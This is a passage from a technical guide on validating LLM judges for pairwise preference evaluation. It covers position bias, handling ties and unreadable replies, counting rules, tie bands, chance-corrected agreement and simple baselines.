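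The best prompt also depended on the dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, the prompts from three popular benchmarks (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench) scored 2.7 to 4.6 points below the base protocol on average, but 3.4 to 4.2 points above it on MT-Bench. One likely reason is that MT-Bench labellers voted for the answer they liked better overall, while the LLMBar labels depend on whether a response follows the instruction.

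### Ties and unreadable replies

An evaluator must also decide whether to let the judge declare a tie. A forced choice produces a winner for every pair, but when the responses are about equally good, the winner may depend almost entirely on the order in which they are shown. But allowing ties does not reliably make verdicts more consistent.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian* at nearly equal length. Four judges compared the summaries in both orders. The prompt placed the article either before or after the summaries, giving eight combinations of judge and layout. Allowing ties reduced order reversals in seven of the eight. But the judges often declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, so the total share of pairs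 whose verdict changed with the order rose in six.

With the article first, adding the option to declare a tie raised that share from 27% to 39% for GPT-5-mini. It also raised the share from 53% to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same layout, even though that model almost never declared a tie.

The judges were most consistent when they could declare ties, judged one criterion at a time, and wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. But under those conditions they declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. With 400 pairs, those rates would leave between 36 and 117 clear verdicts to compare with the signal. An evaluator who allows ties should first try the prompt on a small sample to see how many clear verdicts remain.

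The evaluator's code must then extract the verdict from the judge's reply. Free text is easy to misread because a reply such as "A is accurate, but B follows the instruction" mentions both responses. A fixed format, such as a single letter or a labelled field, is safer.

Even then, some replies will be unusable. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to return a valid verdict on 96% of comparisons from a software-development benchmark. Its few valid verdicts were unusually consistent across response orders, so it would have ranked among the best judges on consistency alone. The evaluator should retry failed calls, report how many still fail, and count them separately from ties.

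### Measuring position bias

Suppose an evaluator has 400 pairs of responses, each from a different instruction, and a signal that picks a winner in every pair. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which takes 800 calls, and may declare ties. A verdict is order-consistent if the judge picks the same response in both orders, and an order reversal if it picks the same slot both times and therefore different responses.

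| Judge's verdicts in the two orders | Pairs | Signal agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Same response both times | 280 | On 224 |
| First slot both times | 60 | In one order but not the other |
| Second slot both times | 12 | In one order but not the other |
| Tie both times | 20 | Not applicable |
| Tie in one order only | 28 | With the other verdict on 18 |

Shi and colleagues use three measures to describe such results. Repetition stability shows how much the judge varies when nothing in the prompt changes. The evaluator sends each prompt several times, finds the share of replies that give the most frequent verdict, and averages this share over all prompts. If there are *N* prompts, prompt *j* has *n*ⱼ replies, and *m*ⱼ of them give its most frequent verdict, then

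repetition stability = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ

This matters because a judge that answers at random will also change its verdict when the responses swap places. With two possible verdicts and three repeats, a random judge would score 0.75 on average, not 0.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same conclusion in both orders, including pairs it calls a tie both times. In the example, it is (280 + 20)/400 = 0.75.

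Preference fairness shows which slot benefits when the verdicts differ. Let *p* be the number of such pairs that lean towards the first slot and *r* the number that lean towards the second. A pair with one tie counts towards the slot that won in the other order. Shi and colleagues multiply each number by its share of all inconsistent pairs and subtract:

*r* × *r*/(*r* + *p*) − *p* × *p*/(*r* + *p*) = *r* − *p*

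They then rescale the result so that −1 means the first slot always wins and 1 means the second always does. This amounts to dividing by the number of pairs, *n*, so preference fairness is (*r* − *p*)/*n*. If the 28 pairs with one tie split evenly between the slots, they cancel out, and preference fairness in the example is (12 − 60)/400 = −0.12.

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges on MT-Bench, where the judges had to pick a winner, and on DevBench, the software-development benchmark, where they could declare ties. The table shows the results for seven of the judges.

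| Judge | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
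| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

GPT-4 gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs of the same prompt, but changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the two responses was reversed. Random variation therefore explains little of its inconsistency.

The direction of the bias depended on the task. GPT-4 very slightly favoured the second response on MT-Bench and more clearly favoured the first on DevBench, so a correction estimated on one could have made the bias on the other worse. Order can also matter when preference fairness is near 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs, but its preference fairness was 0.02 because the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out.

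Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when one response was much better than the other, and that response length had little effect. The first result is exaggerated because they calculated the quality gap from the judge's own win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win, so an inconsistent judge could never show a large gap. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence because they took the gap from a separate leaderboard. They found that GPT-4 Turbo was generally most consistent when the two models were far apart on that leaderboard.

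### Position bias in newer judges

More recent judges still have position biases, though their size varies widely. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three judges with the responses in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response 61% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. All three differences from 50% are statistically significant.

These percentages also put a lower limit on the number of order reversals. In random order, pairs with order-consistent verdicts contribute equally to both slots on average, so any imbalance must come from reversals:

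share of verdicts for the second slot = 1/2 + (*r* − *p*)/(2*n*)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have reversed on at least 22% of pairs, because its (*r* − *p*)/*n* is about 0.22. The minimum is 6% for GPT-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The true rates could be much higher, because reversals towards opposite slots cancel out in this calculation.

Zarei and colleagues ran every pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick an overall winner, their verdict changed between the two orders on 24% to 53% of pairs.

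| Judge | Article first: reversals to first slot | Article first: reversals to second slot | Summaries first: reversals to first slot | Summaries first: reversals to second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

The prompt's layout largely determined which slot benefited. In seven of the eight combinations, the slot next to the article benefited, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. An evaluator whose prompt includes a long document should keep the layout fixed and report it.

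These reversal rates are probably higher than most evaluators would see, because the summaries covered the same articles at the same length and were very similar. But a developer choosing among several samples from one model also compares very similar texts.

Soumik, by contrast, called position bias "negligible" in all five judges tested, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used pairs of identical responses and allowed ties, and the shares of verdicts for the two slots differed by at most 4 percentage points. The judges therefore rarely favoured a slot when the responses were identical, but this is weak evidence about responses that differ slightly, where a tie is less obvious and order can change the verdict.

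### Fixed order, random order or both

Three common ways to order the responses are to use a fixed rule, such as always putting model X's response first, to draw one random order for each pair, and to show every pair in both orders.

A fixed rule for ordering the responses is risky because it can link a response's position to the signal's choice. For example, the evaluator's code might sort the responses by score before building the prompt, so that the signal's choice always comes first. Or the evaluator might build pairs with one deliberately bad response and always put the good one first. In either case, a judge that favours the first position will agree with the signal too often.

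The 400 pairs show how large the effect can be. If ties are dropped and, in each order, the judge picks a winner on 14 of the 28 pairs with one tie and agrees with the signal on nine of those 14, then each single-order run counts 280 + 72 + 14 = 366 pairs.

| Order of the responses | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's choice always first | 224 + 60 + 9 = 293 | 80.1% |
| One random order per pair | 224 + 36 + 9 = 269, on average | 73.5% |
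| Signal's choice always second | 224 + 12 + 9 = 245 | 66.9% |

The signal and the judge are the same in all three rows, but the agreement rate varies by 13 points. Less extreme ordering rules also distort the rate. If model X's response always comes first and the signal picks model X on 70% of the pairs with reversals, the expected agreement rate is about 76%.

Random order removes this distortion on average. If a share *q* of the judge's verdicts depends only on order, the signal's choice will be in the winning slot half the time. If the agreement rate on the remaining pairs is *a*, then

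expected agreement = (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*/2

In the example, *q* is 72/366, or 0.197, and *a* is 233/294, or 0.793, which gives 73.5%. The result no longer depends on which slot the judge favours.

But random order leaves two problems. The first is noise. The 72 reversals act like coin flips, so the number that agree with the signal has a standard deviation of √72/2, or about 4.2 pairs. Another random order would typically move the agreement rate by about 1.2 points in either direction.

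Reversals also pull every signal's agreement rate towards 50%, which makes good signals harder to tell from mediocre ones. If two signals have values of *a* that differ by 5 points, their agreement rates differ by about 4 points when *q* is 0.2, but by less than 2.5 points when *q* is 0.53, as it was for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first.

Showing the judge each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls, but it identifies the verdicts that depend on order, so the evaluator can report them separately and decide how to count them. The evaluator could instead use the same 800 calls to show the judge 800 different pairs, each in one random order. With the rates in this example, that would reduce the standard error of the average agreement rate from 2.0 points to about 1.6. But it would not show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's sensitivity to order, so using both orders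 is usually better for a validation.

Xu and colleagues compared averaging a judge's preferences over both orders with using a random order. They measured whether the verdicts were consistent with each other, not whether they agreed with people. They counted how often a judge preferred response A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no consistent ranking allows. Averaging reduced these cycles by 17% to 44% with GPT-4 Turbo but slightly increased them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose verdicts depended much more on position. Using both orders takes more calls per comparison, and averaging over the extra calls may explain part of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement.

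Making verdicts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. One protocol that Liu and colleagues tested gives the judge its conflicting verdicts and has it make a final decision. This raised agreement between the two orders from 46 to 86.5 on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect, but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

Soumik tried a simpler rule that counts a pair as a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders conflict. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes declared ties, the rule raised agreement with them by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, one response is always better, so every tie counts as an error, and the rule lowered accuracy for all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Judging each pair in both orders reveals the conflicting verdicts, but the result still depends on how the evaluator counts them.

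A better prompt can reduce the number of conflicts. With a minimal prompt, Soumik's rule classed 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons on MT-Bench as ties. With a prompt that asked for scores on several criteria and step-by-step reasoning, the share of ties fell to 12.5%, and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### Estimating the order effect with a model

An evaluator who can afford to swap only some pairs can estimate the order effect statistically. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each competing language model a quality score and each judge an order effect *b*. If *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the quality scores of models *i* and *j*, and *P* is the probability that the judge prefers the response from *i*, then

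log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* when *i* comes first

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* when *i* comes second

A positive *b* means the judge favours the response that comes first. When *b* is 0.5 and the two models are equally good, the first response wins 62% of the time. With the same *b* and scores that differ by 3, the better model wins 97% of the time when its response comes first and 92% when it comes second. The same order effect therefore changes many verdicts when the models are closely matched, but few when one is much better.

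Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every comparison shown in both orders, and then tested methods for combining the verdicts when most of the swapped ones are missing. With only 5% of comparisons swapped, a method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while one that estimated each judge's order effect stayed about as accurate.

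This approach is better for ranking models than for validating a signal, because it estimates each model's overall quality rather than which response in a given pair is better. It also assumes that response order affects a judge the same way in every comparison. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the effect can change between benchmarks, so evaluators using several tasks should estimate the effect separately for each one.

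### When the signal has a position bias too

A signal that scores each response separately cannot have a position bias, but one that reads both responses together can, just as a judge can. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how badly this bias can distort a result.

Kirin studied a small network that predicts which of two replies a person preferred. Its input is a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each reply. The language model is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for every token. An earlier version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but the preferred reply had always come first in the test.

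When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the network was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. On 75.8% of pairs, it picked whichever reply came first in both orders. It picked the preferred reply in both orders on about 19% of pairs and the rejected one on about 5%. In the formula for random order, *q* is therefore about 0.76 and *a* about 0.79, which gives an expected accuracy of 57%, close to Kirin's figure of 57.1%.

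Combining the two orders gave a better result, 64.7%, because the network outputs a number and not just a verdict. Let *s*(*c*, *r*) be its output when the preferred reply *c* comes before the rejected reply *r*, with a positive number favouring whichever reply is first. The output splits into two parts:

content part = ½[*s*(*c*, *r*) − *s*(*r*, *c*)]

order part = ½[*s*(*c*, *r*) + *s*(*r*, *c*)]

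Suppose the output is 2 when the preferred reply comes first and 1 when it comes second. The network picks the first reply both times, but the content part is 0.5, which still favours the preferred reply. When the network picked the same slot in both orders, the content part was right about 60% of the time. The same method works for a judge whose provider gives the probability of each verdict. If the judge returns only a verdict, picking the same slot in both orders gives no information about which response it rates higher.

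The fixed order also made the training results misleading. Accuracy seemed to rise from 83.0% after the first pass through the training data to 94.9% after the second, then fall to 63.0% by the fifth. With both orders combined, it rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3%. The network's bias toward the first slot had grown and then disappeared. A developer who relied on the fixed-order results would have kept the version with the strongest bias.

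Randomizing the response order does not fully protect a validation when the signal and the judge both have position biases. If both receive each pair in the same random order and both favour the first response, they will agree on many pairs for reasons unrelated to quality. The *q*/2 term in the formula assumes that the signal's choice does not depend on the order given to the judge. To make that true, the evaluator should combine the signal's scores over both orders before comparing it with the judge, or at least randomize the signal's order separately from the judge's.

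## Counting agreement: ties, chance and simple baselines

Once the judge has compared every pair in both orders, the evaluator has to turn the verdicts into an agreement rate. On the 400 pairs from the last section, the rate can range from 56% to 80%, depending on how the evaluator counts pairs without a clear winner. To interpret even the 80% figure, the evaluator needs to know how often random guessing or a simple rule would agree with the judge on the same pairs.

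### Where ties come from

A pair can lack a clear winner for four reasons. The judge may declare a tie, change its verdict when the responses swap places, or give a reply that the evaluator's code cannot read. The signal may also give the two responses equal or nearly equal scores.

An evaluator should record declared ties, order reversals and unreadable replies separately because they mean different things. A declared tie is a judgment about the responses, while an order reversal only shows that the judge has no stable preference between them. An unreadable reply may have nothing to do with the quality of the responses. In their RLCD work, Yang and colleagues found that most of GPT-4's unreadable replies either expressed no preference or refused to answer, and that refusals were most common in conversations with offensive content. Dropping unreadable replies therefore disproportionately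 removes those conversations from the sample.

A declared tie can also mean either that both responses are good or that both are bad. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), a study of a training method, gave GPT-4 separate labels for the two cases, "equally good" and "equally bad", and then merged them. Merging them doesn't affect a ranking of models, but a developer choosing training examples might want to keep the good pairs and discard the bad ones.

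How often the signal ties depends on how it computes its scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined automatic metrics for machine translation. On English-to-German translations, COMET-22, a neural network that outputs a decimal number, tied on 1.3% of pairs. GPT-4, prompted to score each translation's quality, tied on 69.6% because it used only a few different scores.

### Four ways to count

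In the 400-pair example, the signal never ties. The judge picked the same winner in both orders on 280 pairs, and the signal agreed with it on 224 of them. Of the other 120 pairs, the judge switched its winner on 72 when the order was reversed and called a tie in both orders on 20. On the remaining 28, it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, and the signal agreed with that winner 18 times.

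| Counting rule | Calculation | Signal | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only order-consistent winners | 224/280 | 80.0% | 50% |
| Count a win plus a tie as a win | (224 + 18)/(280 + 28) | 78.6% | 50% |
| Give half credit for every undecided pair | (224 + 60)/400 | 71.0% | 50% |
| Require an exact match, with undecided pairs as ties | 224/400 | 56.0% | 35% |

The first and last rules correspond to the two set-ups in MT-Bench. In both, Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie unless the same answer won in both orders. One set-up kept ties as a third verdict, so two random judges would agree 33% of the time. The other kept only the votes in which both judges picked a winner, which raises random agreement to 50%.

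Counting only order-consistent winners measures how often the signal agrees with the judge when the judge has a stable preference. This is a sensible main result for a signal that will be used to choose between two responses, because it has to pick one. But it doesn't measure how the signal behaves on the remaining 30% of the pairs.

The second rule also uses weak preferences. In *RICo*, a method for selecting training examples, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score pairs of responses in both orders. They counted a win and a tie as a win, a loss and a tie as a loss, and a win and a loss as a tie. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* also counts a win and a tie as a win, but gives no rule for when the two orders produce opposite winners, which is the most common conflict in the 400 pairs. The signal agrees with the judge on only 64% of the 28 pairs that the second rule adds, so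 including them lowers the agreement rate slightly.

Half credit gives the agreement rate expected if a coin toss settled every undecided pair. Yang and colleagues used a version of this rule in RLCD, giving each response half a win when their code could not extract a preference from GPT-4's reply. This works well for win rates because it keeps every comparison and favours neither model. But it pulls every signal's agreement rate towards 50%, as a random response order does. When Yang and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people, they instead dropped pairs without a clear preference, so their win rates and agreement rates cover different sets of pairs.

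An exact match requires the signal to predict ties as well as winners. A signal that never ties can score at most 70% on the 400 pairs, even if it picks every winner correctly. The rule therefore suits signals that can declare ties and tasks where ties matter. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test eight language models as judges of responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. People often have no preference between two placements, so a judge that always picks a winner would misrepresent them.

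The rule for counting ties can change win rates as much as agreement rates. In one comparison from *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the trained model won 35.8% of the time, lost 20.9% and tied 43.3%. Its win rate is 36% if ties count as failures, 57% if they count as half a win, and 63% if they are left out.

An evaluator who wants to rank systems can also model ties directly. Ai and colleagues used a formula in which ties become less likely as the gap in quality grows. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the strengths of two options and *ν* is the judge's tendency to declare ties, then, leaving out their term for position bias,

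P(tie) = *ν*√(*v*₁*v*₂) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *ν*√(*v*₁*v*₂))

When *ν* is 1, two equally strong options tie 33% of the time. If one is nine times as strong as the other, they tie 23% of the time. This approach uses every verdict, but like the order-effect model in *DIAL*, it is better suited to ranking systems than to validating a signal.

### Reporting coverage

Coverage is the share of pairs that a counting rule includes. It is 70% for order-consistent winners, 77% when a win plus a tie counts as a win, and 100% for the other two rules. Without knowing the coverage, readers can't tell whether a high agreement rate comes from a good signal or from leaving out the hard pairs.

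MT-Bench shows how much the excluded pairs can matter. GPT-4 agreed with experts on 66% of 1,343 votes, and on 85% of the 859 votes that remained without ties. This implies that they agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes.

Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with users' votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Votes left without ties |
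|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude score about 10 points below GPT-4 when ties count, but almost as high as GPT-4 without ties. They gave a clear verdict less often, partly because they had stronger position biases.

The same problem arises when a rule excludes different pairs for different signals. Deutsch and colleagues describe a contest for translation metrics that averaged each metric's correlation over groups of translations. The contest dropped a group from a metric's average if the metric gave every translation in it the same score. MaTESe, which ties often, scored 0.281 on 773 groups, and Metric-X scored 0.270 on 1,133. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296. Deutsch and colleagues also found that rounding Metric-X's scores to a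 few values greatly raised its correlation, because the rounding created ties in the hardest groups and so removed them from the average.

Treating every tie as an error creates the opposite incentive. Under an older version of the correlation that did this, MaTESe scored −0.459, and breaking its ties at random raised the score to about 0.15. The random choices added no information about quality, so the counting rule alone caused the improvement.

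An evaluator can avoid these problems by comparing signals on the same pairs and publishing the number of pairs in each category, as in the table of verdicts for the 400 pairs. Readers can then apply a different rule. At a minimum, the evaluator should report the tie rate beside each result, as *From Feelings to Metrics* does with its win rates.

### Fitting a tie band

A signal with decimal scores almost never produces an exact tie, but a tiny score margin may mean that it can't tell the responses apart. A tie band turns small margins into ties. If the band is *ε*, the signal declares a tie whenever

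|*s*(*x*, *y*₁) − *s*(*x*, *y*₂)| ≤ *ε*

Deutsch and colleagues choose *ε* with a method they call tie calibration. It tries every score margin in the data as a possible value of *ε* and keeps the one with the highest three-way accuracy:

three-way accuracy = (pairs with the same winner + pairs that both call a tie) / all pairs

Suppose an evaluator tries four bands on the 400 pairs, counting all 120 undecided pairs as ties.

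| *ε* | Pairs in the band | Undecided pairs now matched | Correct winners lost | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 224/400 = 56.0% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 34 | 16 | 242/400 = 60.5% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 60 | 34 | 250/400 = 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 84 | 88 | 220/400 = 55.0% |

Widening the band raises agreement as long as the number of undecided pairs it adds exceeds the number of correct winners it loses. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 24 undecided pairs but loses 54 correct winners, so 0.2 is the best of the four widths.

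A single accuracy figure does not show how well the signal predicts ties, so Deutsch and colleagues also recommend reporting precision and recall for ties. With a band of 0.2, the signal predicts 110 ties, and the judge is undecided on 60 of those pairs, so tie precision is 55%. The judge is undecided on 120 pairs in total, so tie recall is 50%. Most of the undecided pairs in this example are order reversals, so the band partly predicts where the judge is inconsistent. An evaluator who wants to predict only the ties the judge declares should leave out the reversals when fitting the band.

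The best band for one dataset may be wrong for another. Deutsch and colleagues fitted bands for the BLEURT-20 metric on translations from 2021 and 2022. For English to German, using the band from the other year changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese to English, the bands did not transfer, probably because people had rated 23% of pairs as ties in one year and 41% in the other.

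Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless fit the band on the test data, because they want to compare metrics fairly and this gives every metric its best possible band. A developer who plans to use the signal on new pairs should instead fit the band on the pairs set aside for choosing settings.

Tie bands can also produce results that don't fit any ranking. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3, and scores within 1 point count as ties, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. This is harmless when each instruction has two responses, but it complicates choosing the best of several.

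### When a tie hides a real difference

A judge may declare a tie because its prompt discourages it from choosing, a possibility the counting rules so far have ignored. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied this problem in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, using a benchmark called TraceJudgeBench. Judges often favour answers with source titles, citation markers or quoted passages, even when these add no substance. A common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues tested whether such instructions also make judges overlook real differences in quality.

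In the first kind of pair, the two answers had the same content, but one also had citation-like features, so the correct verdict was a tie. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. With the strictest prompt, all three declared a tie every time.

In the second kind of pair, both responses had the same final answer and main evidence, but one explained its reasoning slightly more specifically. Two human annotators both preferred the more specific response on only one of 100 pairs, so a tie reflects real uncertainty. The three judges called a tie on 93% to 99.5% of comparisons with the two intermediate prompts, which told them not to reward citations but still let them weigh substance.

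In the third kind, both responses gave the correct answer, but one left out a necessary step. For example, one question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both responses said Coahuila, Mexico, and discussed a group there called the Mascogos, but only one explained how the Mascogos were connected to the Black Seminoles. The incomplete response had the citations. Both annotators preferred the complete response on 91 of 100 pairs, so there is usually a real difference between tied responses.

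Zhao and colleagues ran the 100 pairs of the third kind in both orders with five increasingly strict prompts. The table shows how often each judge picked the complete response. Nearly all other verdicts were ties.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about citations | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Tie if both answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
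| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The collapse in the last column is unsurprising, because under that prompt the judges had to declare a tie when both final answers were correct, even if one was better supported. Zhao and colleagues included it as a stress test. The "correctness first" column is better evidence. That prompt explicitly allowed judges to break ties based on how complete the support was, yet Claude and DeepSeek still declared ties on 28.5% and 21% of comparisons, respectively.

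Claude declared a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs, but people considered only about five of them tied. Picking 42 pairs at random would have found almost four human ties, since people tied on 9% of all the pairs. The figures also imply that Claude tied in both orders on 15 pairs and in only one order on the other 27. Counting a win plus a tie as a win would therefore recover most of the lost verdicts.

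The size of the problem depends on the task as well as the judge. Zhao and colleagues built 50 more pairs from financial questions, in which the worse response skipped a step in the arithmetic. With the "correctness first" prompt, DeepSeek picked the complete response only 46% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude. DeepSeek had done better than Claude on the original pairs.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method, in which the judge first converts both responses to a standard form without citations and then compares the results. With this method, each of the five judges picked the complete response at least 96.5% of the time. But the standard form includes a field for missing support, so much of the judging may happen in the first step. The method also costs more than five times as much as a single call.

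These results mean that a validation should also check the judge's ties. Claude and DeepSeek tied on every comparison of identical responses but still missed many real differences, so a test with identical responses is not enough. A better test adds some pairs in which one response has a known, moderate defect and checks whether the judge notices it. People can also label a sample of the tied pairs. In the 400-pair example, the judge declared at least one tie on only 48 pairs, so two people could label them all in a few hours. If they usually agree on which response is better, the evaluator should revise the judge's prompt and run it again.

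### Agreement by chance

To see how impressive 80% agreement on the 280 decided pairs is, suppose that all the responses come from two systems and that the judge and the signal each pick system 1 on 210 pairs.

| | Judge picks system 1 | Judge picks system 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal picks system 1 | 182 | 28 | 210 |
| Signal picks system 2 | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 210 | 70 | 280 |

A rule that always picks system 1 would agree with the judge on 210 pairs, or 75%. The signal agrees only 5 percentage points more often, and it picks system 2 on just 42 of the 70 pairs where the judge does.

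Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. It assumes that chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept its own overall preference for system 1 but chose independently on every pair. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the expected agreement, then

*P*ₑ = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.47

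The signal therefore achieves a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa falls when the labels become lopsided, even if agreement stays the same. Two raters who both pick system 1 on 90% of pairs will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a negative kappa. Kappa can therefore be low even when the labels are reliable. In one check by Zhao and colleagues, two annotators labelled 200 pairs that were meant to be equivalent. They agreed on 92%, and both chose "equivalent" on 183. If each annotator was the only one to choose "equivalent" on half of the 16 disputed pairs, kappa would be only about 0.07.

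Zhao and colleagues therefore left out kappa and reported Gwet's AC1, which was 0.918 on those pairs. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters agree by luck only on pairs where they are guessing, and treats lopsided labels as a sign that they rarely guess. With two labels, if *π* is the average share of pairs on which the raters pick system 1, then

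*P*ₑ = 2*π*(1 − *π*)

This equals 0.5 when the labels are balanced and approaches 0 as they become lopsided. The table shows how both measures change while agreement stays at 80%.

| Share of picks for system 1 | Chance agreement for kappa | Kappa | Chance agreement for AC1 | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.47 | 37.5% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 | 18% | 0.76 |

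AC1 is useful for checking whether two annotators apply a label consistently, but it's a poor way to check whether a signal beats a simple baseline. The rule that always picks system 1 agrees with the judge 75% of the time, and system 1's share of picks, averaged across the rule and the judge, is 87.5%. The rule's AC1 is (0.75 − 0.219)/(1 − 0.219) = 0.68, the same as the signal's. Its kappa is 0, while the signal's is 0.47. An evaluator who reports AC1 should also report kappa and the full table of counts.

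Kappa also depends on how the evaluator labels the responses. If the labels are "first" and "second" in a random order, each comes up about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises to 0.60 on the same verdicts. This higher kappa includes agreement that the signal could get by favoring whichever system is usually better. That may be fine for ranking systems, but it is misleading if the signal will be used to choose between responses from one system.

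Ties can make labels lopsided too. Ai and colleagues point out that two judges who often call ties will agree often even if they tie on different pairs. If each judge ties on 70% of pairs at random and splits the rest evenly between the two responses, they will agree 53.5% of the time. Ai and colleagues therefore used chance-corrected agreement to compare their eight judges.

### Simple baselines

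Chance correction accounts for how often each label occurs, but not for shortcuts such as preferring longer responses. The evaluator can test these shortcuts directly by running simple rules on the same pairs and counting agreement the same way.

Random choice is the easiest baseline. It scores 50% on decided pairs but 35% with exact matching on all 400 pairs, because a coin flip never predicts a tie. When ties are common, always declaring a tie is harder to beat. This rule reached a three-way accuracy of 53.4% on the English-to-German data that Deutsch and colleagues used. The best metric reached 60.5% with a fitted tie band, and one published metric, REUSE, did no better than the rule.

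If the pairs come from a few known systems, another baseline is to always pick the system that wins more often overall. This rule scores 75% in the two-system example. The evaluator should use separate pairs to identify the better system, because choosing it on the test pairs gives the rule a small advantage.

The baseline of always picking the longer response tests whether the signal is mostly measuring length. Its agreement with people varied widely between the studies described earlier, so a published figure can't replace running it on the actual pairs. How often it agrees with a model judge also depends on the model. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and lengthened them with a reworded copy of each list, without adding new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

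Newer judges can penalize padding. When Zhao and colleagues padded one of two otherwise equivalent answers with text that had no substance, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the shorter answer in 92% to nearly 100% of comparisons. An evaluator should also test "pick the shorter response" as a baseline, because a signal could match one of these judges just by penalizing length.

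The last baseline is an older metric, such as BLEU or ROUGE-L when reference answers exist. A new signal that does no better than BLEU may still be useful if it needs no references, but its developer can't claim it is more accurate.

### Comparing two signals

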